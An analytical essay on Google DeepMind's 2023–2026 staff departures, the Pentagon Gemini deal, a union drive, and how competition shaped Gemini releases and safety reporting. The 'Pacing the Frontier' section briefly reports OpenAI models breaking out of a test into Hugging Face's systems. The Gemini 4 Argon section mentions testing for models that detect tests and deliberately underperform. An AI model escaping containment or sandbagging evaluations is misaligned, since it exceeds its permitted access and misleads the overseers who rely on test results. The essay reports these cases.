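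Nolan notes that Zeki may undercount because it relies on public information. That information can also be out of date. A researcher on garden leave in London may keep listing DeepMind as her employer for months, while many people announce a new job immediately.

The most striking result is the fall in DeepMind's hires for each departure since 2023, although the latest quarter was still under way when Zeki compiled the data. A fall from 12 to two sounds like a rush for the exits, but hypothetical numbers show that it can happen in several ways:

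| Case | Hires | Departures | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| Only departures rise | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| Only hiring slows | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Both change | 84 | 42 | 2 |

Zeki's other figures suggest that the last case is closest to the truth. DeepMind's share of hires in and around Europe dropped from 49% to 18.6% in three years, while hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If hiring in the region grew at the same rate, every 100 hires at the start would have become about 186 three years later, and DeepMind's hires would have fallen from 49 to about 35, a drop of roughly 30%. If its hiring fell by as much worldwide, departures must have roughly quadrupled to bring the ratio down to two.

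But DeepMind's research and engineering staff also more than doubled over the period, at the 27% annual growth that Zeki reports. Four times as many departures from about twice as many people means each employee was about twice as likely to leave as in 2023. This estimate is rough, because the region may not represent the world and one quarter may be unusual. A doubling would still be a serious problem for Google, though a much smaller one than the fall from 12 to two suggests.

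Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI both gained from DeepMind's declining share of hiring in Europe and the neighboring regions. Anthropic was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

Zeki also looked at the team behind AlphaFold 2, the version that led to a Nobel Prize. Of the 29 authors it counted on the 2021 paper, 13 have left DeepMind. That is about 11% of the remaining authors each year, which would not be unusual at a technology company, although Nolan calls the losses heavy. The *Financial Times* reported in July that DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other work in the preceding year, some of them to Gemini.

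### Shares, tiredness and catching up

Three current and two former employees told Nolan that the exits had several causes, including rivals' offers, shares in companies about to go public, frustration at being behind and low morale. The three current employees still worked at DeepMind, so they were describing why they thought their colleagues had left. Google replied in general terms that such moves are routine.

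The hope of profiting from an IPO explains some moves better than others. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one employee told Nolan. The timing fits for people who joined Anthropic in June, about five months before it listed. But a fifth of the leavers in Zeki's data chose Meta, which has been public since 2012. If pre-IPO shares were the main attraction, fewer people should move to Anthropic now that it is public.

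Burnout gives people a reason to leave DeepMind, but not an obvious reason to join Anthropic or OpenAI, where staff also describe very long weeks. It might better explain why some people take a break or move to a quieter company. Exhaustion may also make other disappointments harder to bear. A researcher who would otherwise have tolerated a delayed model might leave after months of 60-hour weeks.

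All the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan for that article said that having to catch up twice in less than five years had hurt morale. People inside and outside the laboratory told Kahn that Google was still bureaucratic and averse to risk, as Shazeer had reportedly complained years before. Alphabet's defenders told him that a company with billions of users and large profits can't take the same chances as a startup. They have a point, but ambitious researchers may prefer a startup because it can take those chances.

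The October departures don't show whether people had been leaving because Gemini was behind. If they had, the release of Gemini 4 in the autumn should have helped retention. But Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October, had stopped working in late April, too early for Gemini 4 to affect her decision. The employees the BBC quoted in October talked about military contracts, not about how Gemini compared with its rivals.

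### From research laboratory to product team

Many of DeepMind's long-serving staff joined before ChatGPT's release, when the lab was best known for its science. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," one former engineer told Nolan, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said research-minded people had started looking elsewhere, and an unusual number were starting companies and taking friends with them. Tighter rules on publishing may have added to their dissatisfaction.

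This explanation fits the best-known exits. Silver and the founders of Discovery Loop left to direct their own research. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, guesses that his motives were also scientific, and notes that Anthropic plans to do more in biology. The explanation fits Shazeer less well, because he first quit Google when it was too slow to turn research into a product.

DeepMind still does scientific research, though the job has changed for scientists whom Google has moved to Gemini. Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science while losing it in language models. Kahn writes that it still has a large team working on scientific problems, but that there is a sense that science is a lower priority than it was just before ChatGPT.

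### The Pentagon deal

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, it signed hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to refuse. But Nolan dates the employees' letter to after the deal and counts more than 580 signatures. The signatories were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Many had already objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021.

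Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He gives his account in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published under the name turntrout. He had tried to change the policy from inside by writing 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules, and by organizing a petition that asked Jeff Dean to oppose the deal. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed the petition, far more than have resigned in protest. If the laboratory has about 6,000 staff, around 4% of them signed.

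Dean supported Anthropic in a court brief but didn't take up Turner's proposal. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who let it lapse. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. No one can know whether that would have worked. A government contract involves more people than the head of a research group, but few employees had more influence with Pichai than Dean.

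Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and could see little of how the Pentagon was using it, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Liguori resigned on 20 October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she learned more about Project Nimbus during maternity leave, returned in August 2025 and urged her team to discuss it. A senior manager refused to put the subject on a meeting's agenda. After the Pentagon deal, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle,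 2026) reports that her resignation letter raised concerns about more than military contracts. She wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society" and called the race to deploy AI agents a terrible idea.

Google has defended the work. In April its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI laboratories, and that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or control weapons "without appropriate human oversight". In October, after Liguori had said that colleagues were afraid to speak, a spokesperson told the BBC that Google has strict policies against retaliation and follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts.

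Of the 2026 departures, these three resignations have the clearest causes, because the people involved have said why they left. But none of the three was a leader of Gemini, and Nolan reports that many employees paid little attention to the Pentagon deal. The deal also does little to explain moves to OpenAI, which signed a similar agreement. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products. Some who left for Anthropic may have preferred its position. Jumper had given no public reason for leaving when Kahn wrote about his departure.

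### The union drive

Other employees stayed and organized. They trace their campaign to February 2025, when Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 staff tied to DeepMind's London office. Google pointed out that no union vote had yet taken place, Fortune (2026) reported.

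Google declined the request on 20 May but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Nolan identifies the body as Acas and reports that the two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles disputes over union recognition, for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a report in *Wired*. Google's spokesperson Tom Hewett replied that the company had acted in good faith from the beginning and had listened to employees on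 both sides.

Google had also agreed that month to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, explains that a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement is not strong evidence of a friendlier attitude toward unions.

By 1 December the organizers were preparing for a vote and hoped that more than half of the 1,200 eligible people would take part. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, two of them told Steinhorn (2026) that they wanted the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that lets armies automate killing. They think Google will listen because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. According to Steinhorn, the laboratory's human resources team is very worried about attrition, and DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years. Employees also credited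 Liguori's public campaign for a softer tone from management, which was considering removing the lifetime ban on criticism from existing contracts.

But the same demand for their skills makes it easy for unhappy employees to leave, and the union effort loses a vote each time one does. Liguori took part in that effort before she resigned. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that many motivated staff could leave and be replaced by people at the start of their careers, in "a changing of the guard". The new recruits would have joined knowing about the Pentagon deal and might care less about stopping it.

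Even a clear victory in the ballot might not give the organizers what they want most, a say over which contracts Google signs. Google argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday. It has a good legal argument, because compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers pay, hours and holidays. The union might therefore find it easier to negotiate over 60-hour weeks and evening calls with California than over the military work that employees formed it to oppose.

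## Whether the pressure reached release dates, safety testing and publication

Long hours and departures don't show that competition changed how Google handled Gemini, because a company can take its time testing and releasing a model even when its engineers work 60 hours a week on it. Google's decisions about when to release the models, what to publish about their safety and which research to withhold are better evidence.

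### The image generator of 2024

In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Its images had included racially diverse Nazis. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google's search organization, wrote on the company's blog that engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

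The Verge's *How Google is changing to compete with ChatGPT* (2024) concludes from conversations with sources at Google that the Gemini app's images got through testing "because everyone felt rushed to ship". Google had attached an older image model to the app to release the feature sooner, so Gemini itself didn't generate the images.

Besides haste, the sources described poor coordination between Hassabis's researchers, who built the models, and Raghavan's organization, which put them into products. In October 2024 Pichai moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, partly to "enable fast deployment of our new models". Google's remedy for a rushed release was also meant to speed up later ones. That could still be an improvement if the earlier delays came from passing work between the two organizations, because Google could then save time without cutting testing.

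This is the reported case in which people at Google most directly linked a faulty Gemini release to pressure on staff. The account is one journalist's summary of what unnamed sources said, but it fits Brin's public admission that Google hadn't tested the feature thoroughly.

### The missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, often called a model card or system card, which explains how a company tested a model for dangerous abilities and what it found. Fortune (2025) argued on 9 April that Google had broken its promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the pledge almost certainly covered it. Google had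 also made commitments at an international summit in 2024.

Google's defense was that the model was still experimental. Tulsee Doshi, the head of Gemini products, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested it for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental didn't make it safer. Doshi also said Google was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. She didn't say this had delayed the card, but it could have, since each new model needs another report.

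Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete report "once per model family". Bankston worried that the company might then stop reporting separately on versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. The full technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models came out in June.

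Sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of violating its international pledges, in an open letter organized by the activist group PauseAI. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* (2025), which relays *TIME*'s report, quotes the letter as saying that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. *TIME* reported that the institute had received the model only after its public release.

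Google may well have finished its own testing before 25 March and then taken three weeks to write it up, so the late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. But outsiders couldn't check this while people were already using the model. A government institute that gets a model after its release also can't help the company decide whether to release it.

The episode seems to reflect competition between companies more than working conditions at DeepMind. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider that a frontier model. No report connects the missing card with anyone's working hours or with Brin's memo, which complained about "nanny products" a month before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

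### Research papers under embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former DeepMind researchers, that the laboratory had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to publish work that competitors could use or that made Gemini look worse than their models. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its teams could still publish.

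Rivalry clearly changed what Google did in this case, though it made the company slower to publish. The embargo keeps an idea from competitors, for much the same reason that a six-month noncompete stops them from hiring the person who had it.

Google has a reasonable case for holding back methods, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google had published. Holding back unflattering results is harder to justify, because customers and safety researchers need to know where a model is weak. If the researchers' account is right, the policy made that information harder to get.

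The embargo also affects working conditions directly. Researchers use their papers to show other employers what they can do, and six months is a long time to wait for credit in such a fast-moving field.

### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out

In May 2026 Pichai announced that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and by 10 August Nolan had counted three missed deadlines. In early September the company's website still listed the model as "coming soon", according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Google never released the model, and *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company unveiled Gemini 4 Argon instead on 30 September.

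Google did not release this model in June, as it would have if it had been determined to release something whatever the consequences. It put up with months of embarrassment instead, including a post on X by Meta's chief AI officer that read "gemini who?"

Most accounts, including those of Cai's sources, attribute the delay to poor performance, above all in coding. Bloomberg's report of 16 July drew on ten current and former employees. According to a summary by the radio station WDEZ, Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results fell short. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026) describes the work as a frantic internal push.

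Shao cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google discarded several candidates because they weren't enough of an improvement over Flash. That standard is as much commercial as technical, because a Pro model costs more to run than a Flash model and few customers would pay for one that was only slightly better.

Safety concerns may also have contributed to the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, says that Google had been discussing the model's capabilities and the industry's safety standards with the US government. The government had already disrupted two rivals. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

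But none of these accounts says that officials or Google's own safety staff held up Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google didn't say so either, although safety would have been a more flattering explanation than weak coding. By contrast, OpenAI said in September that it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues, according to Mills.

Bloomberg's sources also cited Google's size as a cause. Many groups have a say in a release, and the model has to work in Search, Maps and YouTube.

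Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees said poor morale was contributing to late releases. Some blamed the Pentagon deal for the low morale, and others blamed burnout from always feeling one step behind. Google disputed that morale was holding back its models. It said that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted.

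The attrition rate doesn't measure exhaustion among engineers who stay, so Google's figures don't disprove the employees' claim. However, some of the low morale may have resulted from the delay rather than caused it, since a late model is demoralizing in itself. This model was late at least partly because Google had neglected coding the previous summer. Low morale probably made the delay somewhat worse, but nobody has estimated by how much.

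Google released models quickly where it could, putting out four Flash models between May and early September, two of them only three weeks apart. According to the people the *Journal* interviewed, Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different changes at once. Flash also suited Google because the company was short of chips and its customers wanted cheap models.

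Argon's release is more ambiguous. On the day Google unveiled it, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found its performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. If the report was right, Google was less patient with Argon than it had been with Gemini 3.5 Pro, but the employees' reported doubts were about the model's performance, not its safety.

### Safety reports for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

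Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a safety assessment when it released the model in November 2025. In it, Google sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of these thresholds.

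The report uses the word "exploratory" for its approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. That part therefore deserves less weight. The thresholds apply only to severe harm, so a model below all of them can still cause less severe harm.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the report didn't name the outside organizations that had tested the model. He argued that known testers could at least confirm Google's basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer. Google's launch announcement had named several organizations, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the company Apollo Research. But readers can't tell how much any of them examined without knowing which tester found what.

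Mills reports that Google first gave a small group of cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon and took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October. The same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far longer than the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About ten pages cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone. Other sections cover independent outside testing and whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms on them. A model that did this would look safer than it was, which would undermine the rest of the results.

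The US government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI may have influenced the staged release as much as Google's own caution did. Still, the reports for Gemini 3 and Argon suggest that pressure on staff doesn't have to delay safety documents. Competition was at least as intense as in March 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 employees had been describing burnout for months. The criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro may have made Google more careful.

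November 2026 was a harder test because Google counted three Gemini 4 models in that month alone. If Google still publishes a full report only once per model family, the public may know less about the safety of Carbon and Neon than about that of Argon, which scored lower than both on Artificial Analysis' index.

### What Brin and Hassabis said about speed

In the spring and summer of 2026, Brin urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

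The two men's positions conflict less than they seem to, because someone can want every company to slow down and still want to win while the others keep going. A slowdown would also have suited Google, which was behind its main rivals for most of that September, although Anthropic, which had proposed the slowdown, was near the front.

Hassabis's support did not commit Google to anything, and it mattered less than it would have a few months earlier because he had given up running the laboratory in August. Brin holds no executive post either, but he still had a say in Gemini's development.

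In the same month that Hassabis supported slowing down, Google presented faster self-improvement as an achievement, which was closer to Brin's view. On 2 September it released Gemini 3.8 Flash and said that AI agents working in long loops had helped to "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Shunyu Yao, a researcher at DeepMind, called the model "one giant leap for RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. Shao notes that Google had previously described such loops only for narrower jobs, such as building a game or training a robotics model. People may still have directed much of the work on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

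### DeepMind's signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff at Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan connects its timing to the alarm over OpenAI's models, which had recently broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

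akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 signatories, and 191 of them gave Google as their employer. They included Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who both resigned in October over Google's military work, also signed.

Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening, and thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the figures:

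| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share of staff who signed is least certain for Google. Other estimates put DeepMind's staff at around 6,000, which would raise the share to 3.3%, the same as OpenAI's. But some signatories work elsewhere in Google, including its cloud business, and counting only DeepMind's people would lower it again. Either way, Anthropic's staff were much more likely to sign. That may be due more to whom Anthropic hires and the example of its chief executive, who also signed, than to any difference in working conditions.

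Several signatories from Google wrote about competition. Swante Scholz worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophic risks much more likely. Jon Wolverton, a senior software engineer, wrote that AI laboratories seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". His charge is serious, but it concerns the whole industry, and he gives no example of a test that Google shortened or skipped.

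Others were more hesitant. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist, thought pacing AI development would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good without proper care. He signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than a sudden one in a crisis.

None of these three mentioned long hours, so the letter is poor evidence about working conditions at DeepMind. It does show that some of the people building and testing Gemini think the race is going too fast for any one company to leave it safely. Their companies seem to want to slow down but won't do so first.
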